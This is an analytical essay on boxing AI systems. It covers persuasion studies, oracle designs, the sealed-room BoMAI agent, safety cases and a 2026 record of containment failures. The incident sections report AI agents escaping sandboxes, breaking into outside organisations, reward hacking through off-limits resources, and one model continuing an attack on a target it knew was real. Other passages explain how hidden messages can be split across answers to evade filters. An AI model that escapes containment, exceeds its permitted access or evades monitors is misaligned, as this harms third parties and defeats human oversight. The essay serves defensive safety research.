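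*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides better evidence about machine persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Some discussed the proposal with an AI model, others discussed it with a human persuader, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

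The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group (points) |
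|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13 to 14 |

In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on political attitudes, usually measured again after ten months, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

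These results don't show that an AI could talk a trained operator into breaking a rule. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, and they had no instructions to resist and no colleagues to consult. Moving an opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale is also very different from getting someone to disconnect a safeguard. A laboratory could learn more by giving operators a rule, warning them about the model, and paying the model's team whenever an operator breaks it.

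The experiments may also understate the risk, because the models were instructed to persuade by providing information and most conversations were short. An operator might work with a boxed model for months and rely on it for technical facts that nobody else in the room can check. Most of the effect had disappeared after ten months, but that offers little protection if the operator can do the damage within an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims.

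The experiments help answer a question Babcock and colleagues left open about how little information an AI would have to send before it could no longer manipulate the staff. An unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, it lost its lead over the coached debaters but kept about 70% of its effect, using about 350 words per conversation. So any limit that makes persuasion impossible probably has to be well below 350 words per conversation.

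Restricting what the model knows about each operator may help less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which the amount of factual material affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. It also covers a study that found personalised messages significantly more persuasive, so the effect of personalisation remains unsettled.

### Counting the answers

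An oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, is the usual proposal for a box with a narrow output. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that its operators could reset it after each conversation so that it couldn't build up a picture of the people questioning it. They still considered an oracle potentially dangerous because its answers can influence whoever reads them, though probably less dangerous than an AI that can act freely.

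Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two safer designs in 2017, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. One is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers. If each answer carries *b* bits, the list has 2<sup>*b*</sup> entries:

| Output | Possible outputs | Time to inspect them all at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of 3 bits | 8 | 8 minutes |
| One answer of 30 bits | About 1.07 billion | About 2,000 years |
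| Ten answers of 3 bits | About 1.07 billion | About 2,000 years |
| A thousand answers of 3 bits | About 10<sup>903</sup> | Never |

If an oracle can output only 3 bits, a laboratory can inspect all eight possible outputs in advance. Suppose its engineers have written eight patches for a flaw in their server software and can't tell which is best. They check that all eight are acceptable, then ask the oracle to pick one. A hostile oracle would pick the worst, but the engineers have already accepted that one. This is the closest the policy premise comes to a proof. Like the proofs about the walls, it holds whatever program is in the box, but it depends on the engineers having judged all eight patches correctly.

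The list has to include every possible response. If the oracle can remain silent, silence is a ninth outcome, and if it can choose when to answer, there may be many more. The release point therefore has to send something at a fixed time, even if the oracle has produced nothing.

The last two rows of the table show why limiting the size of each answer isn't enough. A thousand 3-bit answers carry 3,000 bits, enough for a message of 375 characters at 8 bits each. The oracle could send a 256-bit encryption key in 86 such answers. To keep the protection of the first row, operators must limit the total number of bits the oracle may ever send, including bits sent by any copy of it.

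A total limit restricts how many questions the engineers can ask, so they have to do most of the work before asking one. They had to write all eight patches themselves, for example. A low-bandwidth oracle can help people choose among their own ideas, but it can't give them new ones.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows much longer answers and is meant to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate anyone. After the oracle answers, a random device sometimes erases the answer before anybody sees it. An automatic system later compares the erased answer with what happened and gives the oracle a score. If people read the answer, the oracle's score is zero, however good the answer was.

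Let *q* be the probability of erasure. The oracle's expected reward for an answer *a* is

*q × (expected accuracy of a, given that nobody reads it)*

This expression doesn't include the effect of the answer *a* on its readers. An oracle that maximises the expression therefore gives the best forecast for a world where nobody reads the answer, and gains nothing by influencing people.

This also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a bank asks an oracle how much money customers will withdraw next month. If the oracle is rewarded for ordinary accuracy, it could predict a run on the bank, and customers who heard the prediction would make it true by withdrawing their money. A counterfactual oracle can't earn a reward this way, because it is rewarded only for predictions that nobody hears.

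People sometimes want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. For example, the oracle might predict that attackers will break into 12 of a company's servers next month. If the staff then repair the weak servers and attackers break into only 2, the prediction was wrong but still useful as a warning.

The design works only for questions whose answers will eventually become known even if nobody reads the oracle's reply. Training is also slow. If the device erases 1% of the answers, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scores. A higher erasure rate would speed up training, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for.

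A more serious weakness is that the argument applies only to a system that maximises this reward. Training might produce a system that pursues something else, and a long answer would give it plenty of room to influence its readers. The safety of the counterfactual design therefore depends on which program is inside the box, whereas the low-bandwidth design limits what any program can output.

### Sealing the operator in with the machine

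The most developed proposal of this kind puts the operator in the box with the AI. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a reinforcement-learning agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They wanted to avoid a problem with ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. An agent that maximises reward over its whole future has a reason to take control of the source of its reward and to stop people from interfering.

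BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these steps. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. BoMAI is myopic, meaning that it chooses its actions to maximise the reward from the current episode only.

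Suppose an episode has 10 steps and useful work earns 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after step 3 and do something on its behalf, it earns at most 3. It could instead finish the task and plant an idea that the operator acts on later, but its reward would already be fixed by then, so the plan would earn it nothing. An agent that cared about later episodes might accept a reward of 3 now in return for control over all its future rewards.

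BoMAI starts with very little information, so in some episodes it hands the choice of actions to a second person, the mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to do this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

The argument so far establishes that BoMAI gains nothing by influencing the outside world. BoMAI also has to believe this, and its experience may not be enough to convince it. It could hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after leaving the room. Both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has seen until somebody alters the stored number. If it believes the second, it has a reason to trick the operator into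 starting a process outside that will change that number.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that uses *ℓ* memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to *β<sup>ℓ</sup>*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. With *β* at 0.1, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with a weight ten billion times smaller. The idea is that tracking how the outside world changes during an episode takes extra memory, which a model doesn't need if it represents the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

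They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything that the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. Their safety theorem is:

*As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI's preferred model is benign in every episode from some point onwards approaches 1.*

The proof assumes that any very accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs. BoMAI's preferred model eventually becomes very accurate. If the penalty is severe enough, it also eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like. So in the long run, the preferred model has to be benign.

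### What the theorem needs

| Assumption | Its standing |
|---|---|
| BoMAI's list of possible worlds includes the real one, and its list of possible mentors includes the real mentor | The lists would have to be so large that no computer could run the agent |
| Accurate models that aren't benign need more memory | Plausible, with weak evidence |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer | Part of the upkeep premise |
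| No information leaves while the door is shut | Supported by a detailed design that nobody has built |
| The program in the room really is BoMAI | False for every language model in use |

As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network among each task's above-average entries. Networks for bigger environments tended to be wider, from 8 units for a pendulum described by 3 numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It compares unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about modelling a room with or without the world around it.

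The physical seal has to contain the operator as well as the machine. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum and a concrete wall, then by a second near-vacuum and a second concrete wall with a metal cage around it to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues say a country or a large company could afford this. They consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and note that a person stops about one every few years. They worry more about the solid support that holds up the glass box, because vibrations can travel through it. They suggest ways to cancel or drown out these vibrations but leave the engineering unsolved.

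Another objection is that the theorem holds only in the limit. It guarantees that BoMAI is harmless after some episode, but nobody can calculate when that episode will come or tell whether it has passed. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the danger before then is small. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, and only much later to learn enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This is a reasonable guess about an agent that begins with no knowledge, but it wouldn't apply to a system trained on much of the internet before its first episode.

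### What the operator carries out

When the door opens, the operator leaves with everything BoMAI wrote. The design sets no useful limit on the amount of output, and it relies on BoMAI having no reason to shape that output to achieve anything outside the room. But BoMAI also has no reason to avoid causing harm outside. For example, if it designs a medicine that will poison people after the episode ends, and the operator can't tell, the poisoning doesn't reduce BoMAI's reward.

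Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correct ones. This is Goodhart's law with the operator's approval as the measure. They don't consider this a dangerous failure, because people can discover the mistake and try again. They suggest that a team could ask BoMAI for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next, becoming better judges over time. This would work well for a mathematical proof, but it is much riskier for a medicine or a change to a power grid, where people may discover the mistake only when it harms them.

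They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Their main reply is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That is true, but an operator who may have been tricked would have to ignore the useful answers too. The room would then be safe for the same reason as a box with no output, and Chalmers's dilemma would return.

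*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the earlier memory penalty to cover a model's internal states, which can store information without using memory cells. It also proposes two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of merely convincing ones.

One variant puts two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question. The operator decides who won, and both agents lose if the door opens before the end. The debate is meant to make a false argument harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes in it. The seal matters because a debater that could affect the outside world might find it easier to seize control of the contest than to win the argument.

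The other variant rewards an agent for improving the operator's predictions. The agent writes something, the operator estimates the probability *p* of some future event, and the agent tries to maximise the score it expects the operator to get:

*ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't*

If the agent's text raises the operator's probability for an event from 50% to 90% and the event happens, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11. If the event doesn't happen, the score falls to −2.30, so misleading the operator raises the score only if the agent is mistaken too. The agent treats future events as fixed when it makes its choice, which removes its reason to bring them about. Like the counterfactual oracle, this variant needs questions that later events will settle. A text can also improve one prediction while giving a false impression of everything else.

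### How harmless answers combine

A boxed AI can do harm even if each answer the box releases is harmless on its own. Suppose the engineers ask the AI for patches to two parts of their server software. One patch records users' login keys in a log file to help with debugging, which is acceptable because only two administrators can read the log. The other publishes the log on a status page, which is acceptable because the log currently contains nothing sensitive. A reviewer who checks each patch against the existing software would approve both, and together they would publish every user's login key.

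This could happen by accident, but a hostile system could also deliberately split a message across several answers. Suppose it wants to send an accomplice the 3-bit message 101. It first sends a random 3-bit number, say 011. It then sends 110, which differs from the first number exactly where the message has a 1. The accomplice compares the two and recovers 101. Because the first number was random, the second was equally likely to be any of the eight possibilities, whatever the message was. Neither number on its own contains any information about the message, so a filter that examines one answer at a time cannot detect it, however intelligent the filter is.

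A filter that remembers past answers can do better than one that checks each answer alone, but it has to know how the pieces fit together. The answers may also go to different people or come from different boxes. Resetting the system between questions stops it from remembering what it has sent, but copies of the same program may still follow the same scheme without communicating if each can work out which piece to send.

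The spending guard can enforce its £100 limit because amounts of money can be added up. A formal model can limit the total number of bits sent for the same reason. But the harm from a set of technical facts can't be calculated by adding up the harm from each one. Two facts that are useless separately may be dangerous together, and whether they are dangerous may depend on a third fact that the reader already knows.

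### Why truth lies outside the boundary

A proof about a box covers events at its edge, but whether a statement is true usually depends on something outside the box. A rule based only on the box's state and the characters crossing its edge therefore can't enforce truthfulness. Suppose the boxed model writes "the backup server is not connected to the internet". The state and the characters could be the same whether the sentence is true or a technician connected the server this morning, so the rule would have to permit the sentence in both cases or block it in both.

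Whether an output is deceptive depends on another unknown, the reader's beliefs. The sentence "Nobody has found a flaw in this program" may be true and still mislead a reader who assumes that somebody has looked. A formal model of deception would need to include the reader's beliefs and how an output changes them.

The exceptions are answers that a simple program can check without outside information. For example, if the question is which prime numbers multiply to give 8,633, the program can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm that both are prime. Requiring the factors in increasing order leaves only one correct answer, so the model can choose whether to answer but can't hide a message in its choice between correct answers.

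Most useful questions have many valid answers, and a model can hide information in which one it gives. For example, if it can choose freely among 2<sup>20</sup> valid proofs of a theorem, its choice can carry 20 hidden bits. The trusted side of the box can prevent this by checking the proof, discarding it, and releasing only the fact that the theorem holds, but then the proof itself is lost.

The network-attacking model's report contains both kinds of claim. If the model writes that a certain input crashes a certain program, a checker can run the program on that input inside the box and see whether it crashes. If it does, the checker can release the claim with reasonable confidence, although people can still use a true description of a flaw in an attack. If the model adds that its suggested repair is safe to install on every customer's servers, checking that claim would require information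 about what those servers run. Even with that information, the checker would have to determine what an arbitrary program will do, which is undecidable.

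## How containment claims are judged in practice

Nobody has proved all four premises of the containment argument for a box that holds a large AI model, but developers still run dangerous models in boxes. To decide whether a box is good enough for a particular test, they have to combine whatever they can prove with measurements, inspections and judgement.

### The case for an imperfect box

Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. According to Babcock and colleagues, he classified boxes by how much information people and the AI exchange, and proposed a way of communicating that allows no hidden messages. He also suggested asking the AI only "safe questions", which people could answer themselves given enough time.

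Under very strict containment, the AI can only answer a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues accepted that this would stop it from persuading people to release it, but doubted that any competitive laboratory would tolerate the restriction. They therefore sorted containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment, such as an off switch within easy reach, takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or the people building it. Heavy containment, such as the multiple-choice box, severely limits what anyone can do with the system, though it may allow a theoretical guarantee against some kinds of failure. In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for the research of the day, but probably not for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

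They defend an imperfect box as a place to test prototypes. They agree with critics such as Vinge that containment is no long-term solution. The goal is a system that shares human values and lets people correct it, which wouldn't need a box. But developers are very unlikely to build such a system at the first attempt, so they need somewhere to run flawed prototypes. A box is useful if it holds a prototype long enough for developers to find the flaw, even if a cleverer system could have escaped. However, developers have to choose the box before they know how clever the prototype is.

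Babcock and colleagues also describe how a system might learn to break out of boxes without having escape as a goal. Suppose a developer rewards a highly capable system for its score in the game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, and such code could set the score to the highest number the game can store. The system might do the same, then find a bug in the software that runs the game and get an even higher score. Its training would have rewarded it twice for breaking out of a box before it reached an ordinary server.

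Besides accurate logs, separate experiments and a clean reset, they want a box to close unintended channels, run automatic checks and make runs repeatable. The checks should shut the system down if it goes somewhere it shouldn't, and the system shouldn't be able to remove them or study them in detail. Repeatable runs let researchers replay suspicious behaviour with more monitoring, but only if all the randomness in a run comes from a recorded starting number.

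In 2017 Babcock and colleagues reported that critical flaws had been found in the previous two years in every major sandbox and virtual-machine product they examined. They recommended combining several dissimilar products, so that a flaw in one wouldn't be enough to let the AI escape. They also wanted the combined system to be easy to use, because a researcher who finds it too restrictive may break an essential part of it to get around it.

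Combining products can create gaps. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) warn in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* that if developers build containment mechanisms separately, they may leave places that none of them controls. They call this stovepiping, a term for building parts that aren't integrated and don't share information. They ran no experiment, and their examples come from voice assistants, image recognition and automated hacking tools, so in 2018 this was only a plausible warning. OpenAI's experience in 2026 provided a real example.

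### Safety cases

A developer who has several mechanisms and no overall proof still needs a way to argue that the whole is good enough. Other industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI in six steps. For the network-attacking model, they might go like this:

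1. Define the system and the decision. The developer wants to run the model against 20 target servers for two weeks.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes, such as "the model breaks into a computer outside the test".
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that thieves can't reach the machines.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts that people can analyse, such as one copy of the model and the program that monitors it.
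5. Assess whether any part could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess whether several parts could cause one together.

The developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. To extend the period, the developer has to make the case again.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer can use in steps 5 and 6: that the AI is unable to cause the outcome in any realistic setting, that the controls in place would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy enough not to, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. The case for a box is of the second kind. A team of attackers assumes that the model will follow its best available strategy, works out what that strategy might be, and tries to show that the controls defeat it. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality,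 strength and how well they would scale to very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

Reviewers may not notice what a safety case leaves out. To counter this, one proposal is for outside experts to write an opposing "risk case" listing the ways the system could fail. Auditors would also keep checking the safety case after approval and withdraw the approval if new evidence undermined it.

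In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say they think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. Engineers in these industries start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases come after development, when the developer has tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their design, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. A case that starts too late can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer has already decided.

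They also object to risk cases, which industry authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected. That is a reason for caution about the format, but it doesn't resolve the concern about omissions. This concern is especially relevant to boxes because the coverage premise is that nothing is missing.

Their point about timing is stronger. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so no one would have written a safety case for its release. Clymer and colleagues do count some internal uses as deployment, but they leave decisions about training for others to work out.

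OpenAI has since moved in that direction. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover alignment training (which teaches a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. For containment, OpenAI recommends letting partly trained models attack the sandbox and every service they could reach during training, so that staff can close any gaps, and keeping records of the agents' activity in storage that nobody can edit. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and required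 a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

### A containment case for one test

A short containment case for the network-attacking model might start from a 14-day test. The model and its 20 targets run on machines in one locked room, and everything that leaves the room has to pass through a small gateway computer that runs seL4. Once a day the gateway sends out a report of exactly 3,000 characters. The developer wants to show that the model does no unacceptable harm outside the room during the test.

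| Claim | Premise | Best available support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data crosses the gateway only through the checking program | Proof | Proved, for the channels in seL4's formal model |
| 2. The checking program sends one report a day, always of the same length | Proof | Proved, given a clock that the model can't influence |
| 3. No other network route leads out of the room | Coverage | Tested, by a program that tries to get out before each run |
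| 4. Radio, heat and power lines carry nothing readable out of the room | Coverage | Tested, by measuring the known kinds of signal |
| 5. The gateway runs exactly the software that the proof covers | Upkeep | Tested, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the software before each run |
| 6. Nobody adds a cable, a shared service or a password during the test | Upkeep | Only audited, from change records and inspections |
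| 7. The 14 reports do no unacceptable harm, singly or together | Policy | Only audited, by expert reviewers |

The conclusion depends on all seven claims. If the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 7%, so the developer can be at least 93% sure of the whole case. Complete certainty about the two proved claims would raise that minimum only to 95%. At that stage, money would probably do more good spent on inspections than on a better proof.

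The two audited claims are the hardest to strengthen. Change records can be incomplete, since a technician in a hurry may not write down a temporary cable. Reviewers can judge the reports only as well as they understand them. Tests are also limited, because a result from Monday is weak evidence about the room on Thursday. The case should therefore state in advance which findings would end it, such as a single failed check on claim 3 or claim 5.

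### The record of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test of hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic and its testing partner believed were offline. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents with permission to use the internet took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a network misconfiguration let a model in training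 at OpenAI reach the internet in September.

Since none of these boxes had a formal model, the table shows which premise the failure most resembles.

| Date in 2026 | Setting | Premise that failed | Scale | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI, internal cybersecurity test | Coverage and upkeep | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, by METR's count | Fewer network routes, stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
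| From April; found in July | Anthropic, tests run with an outside partner | Upkeep | 6 of 141,006 runs; three organisations | Stopped all cyber tests; more monitoring and closer checks on partners |
| 25–28 July | AISI, test with internet access | Policy | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs; no resulting harm found | Internet access only with a specific justification; live monitoring |
| September | OpenAI, training run | Upkeep | One model; monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes | By November, a policy of no live internet in frontier training |

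OpenAI's box had a coverage problem because its designers treated a shared software server as a safe way to supply the agents with tools, but the agents could escape through it. The upkeep problem developed over several weeks. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through that server, and around then an internal team noticed some of the activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the server broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, dealt with the faults it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents got out through a different fault. OpenAI didn't link its models to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed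 to act on them.

This is close to the stovepiping that Pittman and colleagues warned about. Different people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem, but according to the company, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet realise how significant the agents' communication was. The box also failed two of Babcock and colleagues' requirements, because agents in separate experiments exchanged messages and a later group of agents used material that earlier ones had left behind. At AISI, too, some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had created.

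OpenAI's training records resemble the Super Mario example. Some of its models had earned rewards in training after using parts of their environment that were meant to be off limits, and this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. The test then gave the models a strong reason to look for other routes, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. AISI also found that errors in its instructions had sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some of its agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

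In Anthropic's case, the staff were wrong about the box. A misunderstanding with the testing partner left the machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told there was no connection. Anthropic says its models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One model continued its attack after recognising that a target was real, and another stopped.

The review also shows how easily an audit of a sample of records can miss rare failures. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine, as in the check on claim 3 above, would probably have exposed the connection before the first run. The two affected organisations that Anthropic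 reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Similar failures may therefore have occurred at laboratories that haven't searched their records.

### What a proof would have changed

These incidents are strong evidence that upkeep fails in practice, even at organisations with money, skilled staff and a clear reason to be careful. Nobody had proved these boxes secure, so the incidents don't refute any proof of containment. They also don't show that a box proved secure would have held, because nobody has tried one against the same models.

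A proof could have helped Anthropic if engineers had based it on the actual network settings. They would have failed to prove that no route led to the internet, and that failure would have alerted them to the open connection. A proof based on the settings they thought they had would have succeeded despite the open connection. The same applies to a configuration error like the one at OpenAI in September. In both cases, engineers would need to repeat the proof on the real settings after every change.

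In the July incident, some agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, which is the kind of step a verified kernel is designed to prevent. But the agents' main way out was a server, a large piece of software from another company. A proof about the sandbox alone wouldn't have covered the server, and proving the server correct would have been an enormous job. It would have been much easier to remove it and copy the necessary tools into the box beforehand.

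No proof about the box's walls would have prevented the harmful actions at AISI, because they went through a channel that the operators had deliberately opened. AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A policy can therefore become unsafe when operators put a stronger model in the same box.

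Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such a test should be completely cut off from the internet. This would have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review, and it would have kept AISI's agents from contacting anyone outside. It wouldn't have stopped the agents at OpenAI from communicating with each other or taking over internal machines, and Babcock and colleagues had already pointed out that physical disconnection doesn't protect logs or hardware. Cutting off the internet would also have made AISI's test less realistic, since a human attacker has internet access.

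### Several layers and one cause

Babcock and colleagues, like OpenAI, recommend defence in depth, which means surrounding a system with several different protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. By contrast, the argument in the containment case fails if any one of its seven claims is false.

Suppose a box has a sandbox, a firewall and a monitor that shuts the system down. Each fails in 1% of runs, and the failures are independent, so that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. Then the chance that all three fail in the same run is

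*0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001*

or one in a million. Now suppose that each layer still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator's password. The shared cause occurs in 0.1% of runs, and separate causes account for the other 0.9% of failures in each layer. The chance that all three fail becomes roughly

*0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001*

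or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times worse. Extra layers don't help if the same cause disables them too.

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Chance that three layers all fail | Chance that ten layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

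The chance of an escape also depends on the number of runs. Over 141,006 runs, a failure rate of one in a million gives about a 13% chance of at least one escape, and a rate of one in a thousand gives about 141 escapes on average.

A capable AI system can itself be a common cause of failure across layers. If a layer fails only when the system is clever enough to find its flaws, a system that gets past one layer will probably get past the next, so the last row of the table is closer to the truth than the first. OpenAI warns in its technical report against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and advises developers to expect attacks on the controls themselves.

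Testing introduces another common cause, because developers deliberately remove layers of protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but it leaves containment almost entirely to the box. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its ordinary products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, and a model can disregard instructions.

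OpenAI has since expanded monitoring more visibly than any other layer. When it replayed the July incident with its new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident. The September escape was new, so it is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But 15 minutes is ample time to send out a password, so this kind of monitoring limits the damage from an escape without preventing it.

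Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release while it strengthened its systems. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In Babcock and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has moved from light containment to at least medium containment.

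Even a strong set of layers can weaken as people change the systems around it. OpenAI warns in its technical report that several unrelated changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap, and that it's "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". By November the company had teams of its strongest models repeatedly trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. This directly tests whether the layers have been maintained. Using models as capable as the one in the box makes sense because they are likely to find the same gaps. The test is less reliable when the boxed model is stronger than the testing models, or when a testing model finds a gap and doesn't report it.
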